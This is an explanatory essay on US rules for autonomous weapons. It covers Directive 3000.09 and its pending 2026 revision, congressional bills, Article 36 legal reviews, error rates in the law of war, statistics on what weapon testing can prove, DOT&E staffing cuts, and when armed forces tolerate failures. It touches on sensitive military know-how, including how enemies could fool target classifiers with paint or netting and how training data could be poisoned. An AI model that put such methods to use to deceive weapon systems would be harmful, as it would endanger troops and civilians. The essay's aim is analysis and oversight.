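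The directive requires reliability tests but sets no passing score. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests "assess" the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, in a way that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. They could approve a weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 50 engagements, or one that does so once in 5,000, if all three thought the risk acceptable. A single maximum error rate for every weapon would make little sense, since a torpedo hunting submarines in mid-ocean endangers far fewer bystanders than a drone hunting trucks in a town. The directive could still require the officials to write down a maximum for each weapon, but it does not.

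A weapon must go through both reviews again if new algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. This complicates the use of AI. The Pentagon wants weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly because an enemy will adapt, but an update large enough to matter in combat may also be large enough to need a new review. The directive's only guidance on which updates need one is the phrase "substantially differ".

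### Waivers, and what is known about approvals

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review, in which three senior officials confirm that a weapon's testing and legal review were done and were good enough. In 2012 the Pentagon specified that a waiver could not cover the legal review itself. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but separate parts of the directive still require the services to test their weapons and have lawyers examine them. On paper, a weapon with a waiver still has to go through both.

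A provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. According to the Congressional Research Service, another law requires an annual report to those committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

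The public knows very little about how often officials have approved autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed offensive ones, but no official denial either. The best early evidence is in *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. He reports that Frank Kendall, who as acquisition chief would have had to sign any approval, had seen nothing close to a lethal autonomous weapon.

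If few weapons have come up for review, demand may have been low, or programme managers may have avoided the review by keeping an operator in charge of choosing targets. A semi-autonomous drone needs none of these signatures. If managers did avoid the review, the directive has limited some autonomy without anyone rejecting an application, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Pentagon fields whatever it can build.

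### The revision due in September 2026

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum doesn't specify which rules to change. In it, Trump calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and also tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

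The revision was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is still the only guide to what the rules require. The defence committees might learn of a change before the public does, because the Pentagon must notify them of any modification within 30 days and explain it.

Senator Gallego asked about the dangers of a hasty revision and raised one that civilian regulators rarely face. An enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, so that the country hosting American forces restricts access to its bases or airspace. An error rate measured in tests would then be a poor guide to how the weapon performs in combat, because the enemy would be trying to create the situations in which the software fails.

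Horowitz is less worried and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. His view is only partly supported by the record of the Pentagon, which has routinely bought systems that missed their reliability requirements.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. Interest grew after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the annual defence bill in June.

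The Senate draft would write the existing senior review into statute, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive. It would also require DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to make sure that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments" and are robust enough to minimise failures. That wording comes almost directly from the directive and specifies no failure rate. The Pentagon has meanwhile asked Congress to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

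The draft bill would bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS notes that the text does not explain what this judgement would look like. The bill does require that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would make it much easier to find out afterwards why a weapon attacked the wrong object.

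The most useful provision for measuring reliability may be a repository of incidents, which would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. American civil aviation has had a national system for reporting near misses since the 1970s. To calculate an error rate, the Pentagon would also have to count how often each weapon was used, because 20 wrongful attacks would be a rate of 20% in 100 uses but 0.02% in 100,000.

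The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department. Three House members went further in a separate bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, commanders would have to check any AI-generated target against a non-AI source. This would help only if the other source is independent. The bill exempts missile defence, as the directive largely does.

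Both committees approved their versions of the defence bill in June, and the Senate committee sent its version to the full chamber on 15 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Liang wrote that summer that the full Congress might not pass the rules on autonomous weapons. Negotiators could replace them with the House's lighter version.

### The legal review

Most countries have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires many to review their weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

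More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but perhaps only 20 are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. They include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. China and Russia have also joined, but they publish little about what they do. No outside body checks the reviews, and states don't have to release the results.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country. It still reviews its weapons, under a Pentagon policy from 1974, three years before the protocol. Military lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a treaty specifically bans it. They also look for legal limits on how troops may use the weapon. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Pentagon asks for the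 preliminary review before formal development, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. Israel, which is also not a party to the protocol, says it reviews new weapons too.

A lawyer can judge whether a rifle is lawful largely from its design and ammunition. The legality of a weapon that recognises targets with software depends on how often and where the software makes mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, partly addressed this in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). The guide advises reviewers to consider how accurate and reliable a weapon's targeting mechanism is, including its failure rate, but does not say what rate would be too high.

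### Error rates in the law of war

The law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. None of these rules specifies a permitted error rate.

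International judges have occasionally had to consider numerical estimates of a weapon's accuracy. In May 1995, forces under the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that at that range a rocket could land about a kilometre off target in any direction, and that each one scattered submunitions over a wide area. It concluded that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city. The ruling applied to their use against Zagreb, and the same rockets might have been lawful against a large army camp in a desert.

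The tribunal had less success when it tried to set a general margin of error. Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general whose troops had shelled the town of Knin. His trial judges assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it. They treated shells that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack, and convicted him in 2011. The next year, the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not based it on evidence, and they acquitted him by three votes to two.

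States can write a reliability standard into the law of war. A 1996 protocol on landmines, to which the United States is a party, requires anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. No more than 10 percent may fail to do so within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. However, a self-destruct timer is much easier to test than software that has to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

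The duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon creates a kind of reliability standard, but it depends on which other weapons are available. Suppose an army has a drone that attacks the wrong object in 1 percent of engagements, or about 50 times in 5,000. If the army also has enough drones that can do the same job with an error rate of 0.2 percent, using them would cut the number to about 10, and planners would find it hard to justify using the worse model. If the better drones don't exist or are all in use elsewhere, the 1 percent error rate might be lawful.

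### Matching a reasonable soldier

Many military lawyers would hold a machine to the same standard as people. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *"Out of the Loop"*, argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. They say such a weapon should not fire if the doubt about a target would make a reasonable person in the same circumstances hesitate. The law does not demand perfect soldiers, so it would be odd to ban a machine for mistakes that a careful soldier would also make.

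In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It also wouldn't be prone to the "scenario fulfilment" that Navy specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes. A 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service makes a related argument, that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

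This standard is harder to apply to software because a programmer may have to state as a number how confident the weapon must be before it fires, which a soldier never has to do. If a drone fires whenever it is at least 95 percent confident, and its confidence estimates are accurate, up to one in 20 of its attacks will be wrong. Someone has to decide whether a reasonable soldier would accept that error rate. Armed forces also rarely publish how often their soldiers misidentify targets, so there is seldom a human error rate to compare with the machine's.

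### Errors that repeat

Even if a machine and a soldier have the same error rate, their mistakes can follow different patterns. Scharre argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that people tend to make different mistakes from one another, while identical machines are likely to fail in the same way in the same circumstances.

Suppose soldiers and drones each attack the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements. If 100 soldiers fire at one target each and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack, and usually there will be only one. If 100 drones with the same software meet a column of farm vehicles and all make the same decision about it, the chance of any mistake falls to 0.1 percent, but a mistake would mean 100 wrongful attacks at once. Both cases average 0.1 wrongful attacks, so a test based only on the average would rate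 the drones and the soldiers as equally safe.

A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a farmer for a fighter generally has not committed a war crime. But a commander who sends out 5,000 drones with a known error rate of 1 percent can expect about 50 wrongful attacks, even without knowing which ones they will be. Lawyers usually assess attacks one at a time, and each of these has a 99 percent chance of hitting a proper target. Assessing the whole campaign makes the case for a stricter test much stronger, because the commander can predict the harm and could reduce it by using fewer drones, waiting for better software or keeping the drones away from farms.

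Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, thinks criminal law is poorly suited to many of these cases. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making the state that uses the weapon liable for the harm, much as civilian law makes some companies pay for harm from dangerous activities even when they were careful. Liability would give governments a financial reason to reduce errors, though it would not set a maximum error rate. It would also help the victims, whom the Pentagon's approval process doesn't represent.

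The ICRC wants limits on use instead. Its 2021 position calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to a limited time, area and number of attacks, with a person able to step in. These restrictions would limit the damage from a repeated error even if nobody knew the error rate precisely. The Pentagon already asks for limits on time and area. But the US government does not support a ban, and Directive 3000.09 allows an autonomous weapon to target people if the senior officials approve it.

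## What can testing prove about an AI weapon before it is fielded?

Neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the law of war sets a maximum error rate, so officials have to judge how much error is acceptable. They also need to know roughly how often the weapon makes errors, and until troops have used it, most of the evidence comes from tests. An affordable number of tests can show that a weapon usually works, but not that it almost never attacks the wrong object. If the weapon's software was trained on examples, engineers have little other evidence of that.

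### Three kinds of test

The Pentagon tests weapons in three ways, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for design faults before production starts. In operational testing, typical troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, usually with copies from the first small production run. In live-fire testing, testers shoot at the system to see whether it survives, or fire it at realistic targets to see what it destroys. For a drone that recognises vehicles, engineers might test it first on recorded video, then on parked trucks on a range. Later, an infantry company might use the drone while another unit jams its radio and hides trucks under netting.

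Each military service runs its own operational tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves the test plans for major programmes, analyses the data separately and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), a major programme can't go beyond its first small production run until DOT&E has submitted its report. The official who decides on production considers the report but may go ahead even if it is unfavourable, which is how systems that missed their reliability requirements have gone into full production.

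DOT&E therefore has more power over the test than over the weapon. If a test plan leaves out jamming, DOT&E can refuse to approve it and delay the programme until the plan improves. If the weapon then does badly in a proper test, DOT&E can only recommend fixes and make sure Congress knows.

### What the faster routes can leave until later

In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major Pentagon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The Pentagon has three quicker routes for weapons and their software, and an AI weapon might take any of them.

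| Route | Intended speed | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | No fixed limit | DOT&E must report before full production |
| Middle tier (the "fast track") | Up to five years | A test strategy is a condition of entry, but DOT&E approves it only for programmes on its oversight list |
| Urgent capability | Under two years | Some operational and live-fire tests can wait until troops have the weapon |
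| Software | First version within a year of funding, then updates at least yearly | A more limited assessment can replace the full operational test of a release |

The rules don't let a programme on any of these routes skip operational testing altogether. Even an urgent weapon needs a plan for assessing it after deployment, and the results help officials decide whether to keep it. The middle tier is the biggest loophole, because the law does not explicitly put it under DOT&E's oversight. DOT&E staff told auditors the services might use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

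Military Times reported that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more middle-tier programmes. In February 2026 it was still overseeing only about 15 of some 110. The services may have tested the other 95 or so thoroughly, but DOT&E did not oversee that testing.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a missile works in all 30 of its test firings. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent firings is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time, and call it the 95 percent upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a bound of approximately

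3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 firings the bound is about 10 percent. So after 30 successes in a row, the Pentagon still couldn't rule out a missile that fails one time in ten.

The table shows how likely missiles of different quality are to get through a test without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of 30 clean firings | Chance of 300 clean firings |
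|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | Almost none |
| 10% | 4% | Almost none |

Thirty test firings will usually expose a very bad missile, but they barely distinguish a good one from an excellent one. A missile that fails one time in 100 passes almost as often as one that fails one time in 1,000. Testers could tell them apart with a few thousand firings, but at $1 million a missile that would cost billions.

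One failure in *n* firings raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. If a programme planned 300 firings without a failure to show that the rate was below 1 percent, and one firing failed, it would have shown only that the rate was below about 1.6 percent. It would need about 170 more firings without a failure to reach 1 percent.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the weapon's real use. If testers divide 30 firings equally among desert, forest, snow, town and sea, each gets six. Six firings in snow without a failure are consistent with a failure rate there of up to 39 percent. Averaging over all 30 hides this uncertainty, much as averaging hid the faults of the Navy helicopter targeting system that DOT&E criticised in 2014.

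Firing at targets also reveals very little about wrongful attacks. To measure these, testers must show the weapon many harmless things and count how often it selects one as a target. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. To show beforehand that the rate would be no higher, the Army would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights past its batteries without a mistake, 50% more than coalition aircraft flew in the 30-day campaign.

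The Army could still have known, because training exercises had already shown that the encrypted identification system worked badly. Testers can find a specific fault by creating the conditions that trigger it, for example by flying an aircraft with a broken transponder towards a battery. Tests are much better at finding such faults than at proving that no others remain.

Simulation is a cheap way to run more trials. GAO describes digital models of the Army's vehicle test ranges, which let testers run far more trials than they could outdoors and add weather that may not occur on the day of a live test. But even a million simulated runs without a failure show only that the software works in the simulator. If real snow confuses a sensor in a way that simulated snow doesn't, more runs won't reveal the problem. The Pentagon therefore requires officials to check a simulation against reality and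 formally approve it before testers rely on its results.

### How civilian regulators reach one in a billion

No manufacturer can show by flight testing alone that an airliner meets the FAA's guideline of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

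Self-driving cars pose a milder version of the problem. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the road for every 100 million miles driven. To show by mileage alone that its cars were no worse, a maker would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death. It can collect that many miles only by putting the cars on public roads, which means much of the testing happens in use.

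The FAA relies heavily on evidence about an aircraft's design. Suppose an aircraft has two separate hydraulic pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and loses control only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing control in any given hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can support the figure for one pump with 300,000 hours of failure-free operation, which is feasible on test benches and in earlier aircraft models, and then multiply to get the chance that both fail. The FAA also expects them to look for anything that could disable both pumps at once, such as a shared power supply.

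For conventional software, engineers get the equivalent evidence by tracing the code to written requirements and testing each decision in it. The 737 MAX showed that neither method is perfect, but together they let the FAA make a reasoned judgement about failures that no test would find.

Both methods fail for learned software. The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI, notes that the decision logic of such systems comes from patterns in the training data rather than from rules developers write by hand. A reviewer can't find the line of code that tells a neural network not to attack ambulances, because no such line exists. Training the network twice on the same data can even produce two different models.

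Adding a second neural network as a backup improves reliability less than adding a second pump. If two networks each misread one vehicle in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would misread the same vehicle only once in a million. But networks trained on the same pictures of tanks tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be almost as bad as one in 1,000. Checking a camera-based identification with radar would be better, because the two sensors share fewer blind spots.

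Engineers can still get strong design evidence for the parts around the network. A conventional program can stop a drone from attacking outside a set area or after a set time, and reviewers can check that program line by line. This makes the Pentagon's requirement to limit autonomous attacks in time and area especially useful for AI weapons. The drone could still hit the wrong vehicle inside the area, but engineers can limit the damage without having to estimate the network's error rate.

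Civilian regulators have approved learned software when its mistakes would do less harm or a person could catch them. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Test data can show that software has an error rate of a few percent, which may be good enough for assisting a radiologist but is far too high for a system that could crash an airliner.

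### Unfamiliar inputs, enemies and updates

A network may do well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier makes mistakes on 1 percent of familiar scenes and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. A test in which 2 percent of the scenes are unfamiliar would correctly measure an error rate of about 1.6 percent. In a war where 40 percent of the scenes are unfamiliar, the same software would have an error rate of 12.6 percent.

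An enemy makes this worse by deliberately looking for the unfamiliar scenes. A classifier that misreads one vehicle in 1,000 might misread nearly every vehicle with a certain pattern of paint or netting. Testers who choose vehicles at random will probably never see that pattern, but an enemy who finds it can put it on every vehicle and raise the failure rate from 0.1 percent to almost 100 percent. The 3/*n* rule assumes that use resembles the test, so it doesn't hold against an opponent who studies the weapon. Testers can try to deceive the software themselves before it is fielded, but they will find only the tricks they think of.

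Developers respond to new tricks by updating the software, which creates a third problem. If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure and engineers then retrain its network to recognise a new decoy, those trials tested only the old version. The new version probably behaves the same way on most inputs, but retraining can also make a network worse at something it used to do well. The Pentagon's testers may combine old results with new ones, but they must check whether later changes to hardware or software have made the old results misleading. If a weapon gets a new network every month and each version is fired 30 times, there will never be more than 30 firings that certainly apply to the current version.

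Replaying stored video through each new version is much cheaper, and testers can do it thousands of times overnight. It catches most cases in which an update breaks something that used to work, but it can't show how the new version reacts to scenes nobody has recorded.

### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The Pentagon's 2024 manual addresses many of these problems. It divides the data for an AI model into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, and it must not overlap with the other three. If developers could see this set, they could tune the model to pass the test without improving its performance in the field.

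Some of the hidden examples must differ in kind from the training data, so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change. Testers also have to try attacks on the software. These include evasion, where someone disguises an input to cause an error, and data poisoning, where someone tampers with the data that developers use to build or check the model.

Test plans have to include accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. Precision matters most for avoiding wrongful attacks, but it falls when real targets are rare, as in the earlier radar example. A test set with too many targets would therefore make a classifier look more precise than it would be in the field. The Department of Defense asks for test data that represent real operations, which guards against this error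 if testers follow this guidance carefully.

Testers also have to find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they can notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. A test of this kind that included a faulty identification system might have revealed the problem that the crew of the Gettysburg later met in combat.

Testing continues after fielding. Programme managers must decide in advance what would trigger a new round of tests. Testers must support monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives, and help ensure that users can return to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise argue that testing should be a continuing process that starts at the beginning of a system's life.

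The manual explains how to measure a weapon's performance but sets no maximum error rate, so officials can't use it to decide what result is good enough. The December 2024 version also excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots and other software built on large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon said it would add them when test procedures matured. Until then, a programme that uses a language model to help choose targets has to satisfy the general testing rules, but the detailed AI procedures don't cover that model.

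Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and separate guidebooks set out how, according to a 2025 webinar by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. The Pentagon published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025. Programmes can generally choose whether to follow such guidance. The Pentagon's developmental testers admit on their web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods and tools they need are still emerging.

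### Testing earlier

GAO has suggested a way to speed up testing without doing less of it. For a December 2025 report, its auditors compared the Pentagon's test policies with how leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software. They also visited three military test organisations and examined documents from eight weapons programmes. The companies involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated cycles, use detailed digital copies of the product, and continually ask users for feedback.

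Auditors found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for urgent and software programmes. The policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which receive most of the money, largely lacked them, and the auditors saw no evidence that any of the eight programmes had put them into effect. Some delays had simple causes. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said testers had historically not shared their findings until someone signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs.

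GAO thinks weapons programmes start with optimistic assumptions that testing later shows to be wrong, so it doesn't consider testing the main reason weapons arrive late. If GAO is right, cutting tests would often delay the discovery until troops had the weapon. But GAO compared written policies and did not measure whether programmes that test like a leading company end up with more reliable weapons. The comparison is also limited because companies that make cars or phones have no enemy trying to make their products fail.

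GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the last, which would have required its testers to get continuing feedback from users. According to GAO, all 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish some of the changes until January 2028. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce oversight of testing. GAO had already drafted its report and did not assess the order.

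### Fewer people to check the tests

DOT&E had already lost most of its staff. In May 2025, less than six months after the office issued its AI manual, Hegseth told it to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian workforce. GAO's study of the results, conducted between January and June 2026 using staffing records and interviews, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times puts the starting figure at 126, which fits the cut of nearly 100 posts reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

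DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, GAO's figures show that the office's workload rose from about three programmes per post to nearly four. Staff said they now covered programmes in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare, which includes jamming. DOT&E also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, although it created new units for cyber and space.

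A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any that had. Much of its evidence came from DOT&E's remaining staff, who had an interest in criticising the cuts but also knew best what they no longer had time to check.

For AI weapons, the loss of expertise may matter more than the number of posts. An experienced engineer can review a missile test with methods that have changed little in decades, but judging whether a hidden data set differs enough from the training data takes skills that are scarce and well paid outside government. Officials in several services told GAO they struggled to compete with private employers for the people they needed.

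### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) contains some of the little public evidence on how Pentagon teams manage the risks of AI in practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The department reported 378 AI uses, and GAO warned that ten selected cases can't show how common any problem is.

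Officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A careful team should find risks, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The four teams that had found none may have had safer or less advanced projects, or may not have looked hard enough, and the survey doesn't show which.

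The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Officials on seven projects said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, but those on the other three didn't know. Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these officials may not have had a plan yet. But monitoring is how the Pentagon would notice that a model had met unfamiliar conditions or that an enemy had learned to deceive it. Without it, a team has to rely on tests that may no longer apply.

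The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which advises teams on these matters, is also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Learning from use

Hegseth has argued for taking more of these risks. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the Pentagon should accept a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops don't have to fight without it. In a January 2026 speech reported by NPR, he said that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", apparently meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend.

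The statistics partly support him. An army that fires a new drone 30 times on a range without a failure learns that its failure rate is probably below 10 percent. An army that uses 3,000 of them in a month can measure a 10 percent failure rate to within about one percentage point, in combat and against enemy jamming. If its engineers can send out fixes within days, it may have a better drone by the end of the year than a rival that spent the year testing. DOT&E's own leaders made a similar point before the cuts, in slides predicting that the advantage in future wars would go to the side that could fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably (DOT&E, 2024).

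Learning from failures in the field works only if the army finds out what each weapon did and can tolerate the failures. A miss by a cheap attack drone meets both conditions fairly well. The operator often sees the miss on video, only one drone is lost, and the next version may do better. For such failures, long testing before fielding can easily do more harm than good.

Learning from failures in the field works much less well when a miss kills people on the weapon's own side. When a defence battery fails to stop a missile, the lesson is also clear, but there may be casualties, as there were at Dhahran in 1991.

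Friendly fire incidents also give an army clear information, but they are rare. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. That rate was unacceptable for the airmen, but it can't be estimated precisely from two cases. The better way to study friendly fire is to look for its causes before fielding, by testing the weapon with broken transponders, missing radio links and tired crews.

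Learning from use works worst for errors that kill civilians, because armed forces often can't tell who was in a truck they destroyed, especially behind enemy lines. If a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a military vehicle and destroys it, the log may record a successful attack. Engineers who train the next version on that log would reinforce the mistake, so the error rate could rise while the recorded success rate improved.

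An army can collect large numbers of trials more safely by fielding the software but leaving the choice of targets to its operators, and recording what the software would have attacked. If analysts identify 3,000 harmless objects and the software proposed attacking none of them, its false-positive rate on objects like those is probably below 0.1 percent. The analysts need separate evidence of what each object was, because an operator who simply agrees with the software adds no information about its mistakes.

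## Why would armed forces accept failures that civilian regulators refuse?

The best reason for armed forces to accept failures that a civilian regulator would refuse is that switching off a faulty system can leave people in danger. If a navy switches off a faulty air-defence system during a war, enemy missiles keep coming and sailors may die, whereas passengers can take another flight when a regulator grounds an airliner. There are also worse reasons. For example, people whom a weapon harms by mistake can rarely sue anyone.

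### When an imperfect weapon is worth using

The case for tolerance can be put as a rule. Field the system if

*pV* > *qH*,

where *p* is the chance that it prevents a loss, *V* is the value of what it saves, *q* is the chance that it causes wrongful harm, and *H* is the size of that harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated air-defence system has a 5 percent chance during a deployment of stopping a missile that would kill 40 sailors. On average, it saves two lives. Its worst mistake would be to shoot down an airliner with 200 people aboard. If *q*, the chance of that mistake during the deployment, is 1 percent, the system also kills two people on average. At any lower *q*, leaving the system on saves more lives than it takes.

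No aviation regulator would approve a product with a 1 in 100 chance of destroying an airliner, but the FAA can turn down a new aircraft without leaving anyone undefended. Civilian regulators also relax their standards when refusal would lead to deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can let seriously ill patients try treatments it hasn't approved if they have no comparable alternative.

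The acceptable error rate also depends on the threat. If the chance of stopping a deadly missile falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent because the enemy is running out of them, the break-even chance of hitting the airliner falls to 0.1 percent. A setting that made sense last week would then be too risky, even though the ship and its software haven't changed.

The rule is too generous in one respect, because it compares the system only with having no system. The ship might also be able to run the system in a cautious mode, in which an officer must confirm each target.

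| Mode | Chance of saving the 40 sailors | Chance of hitting the airliner | Average sailors saved | Average passengers killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cautious | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both modes pass the test of being better than no defence. But switching from cautious to fast saves an extra 0.2 sailors and kills an extra 1.4 passengers, so the cautious mode is much better. Patriot's record in 2003 looks similar. The batteries killed three airmen and probably stopped nine missiles, which is easily better than no defence. But the Army could have narrowed the criteria that made a Tornado look like a missile and kept most of the protection.

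The calculations so far count every life equally. If a commander gives each outsider's life a weight *w*, the rule becomes *pV* > *wqH*. In the first example, the highest acceptable chance of hitting the airliner becomes 1 percent divided by *w*. It rises to 2 percent if a passenger counts for half as much as a sailor and to 10 percent if a passenger counts for a tenth, and at a weight of zero any error rate is acceptable. The weight can also change which mode the ship uses, because at one tenth the extra 1.4 passengers count as only 0.14 of a sailor, so the rule favors the fast mode.

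Some ethicists defend giving less weight to harm to foreign civilians than to harm to a state's own soldiers. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argue in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005) that a state's duty to protect its soldiers can come before its duty to spare foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer reply in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that soldiers should take as much care around the other side's civilians as they would around their own. Armed forces don't publish the weights they use, and many commanders would deny having any. But courts and legislators influence these weights by deciding whether people face consequences for their mistakes.

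### Why victims rarely win in court

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system, claiming that its design was defective. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

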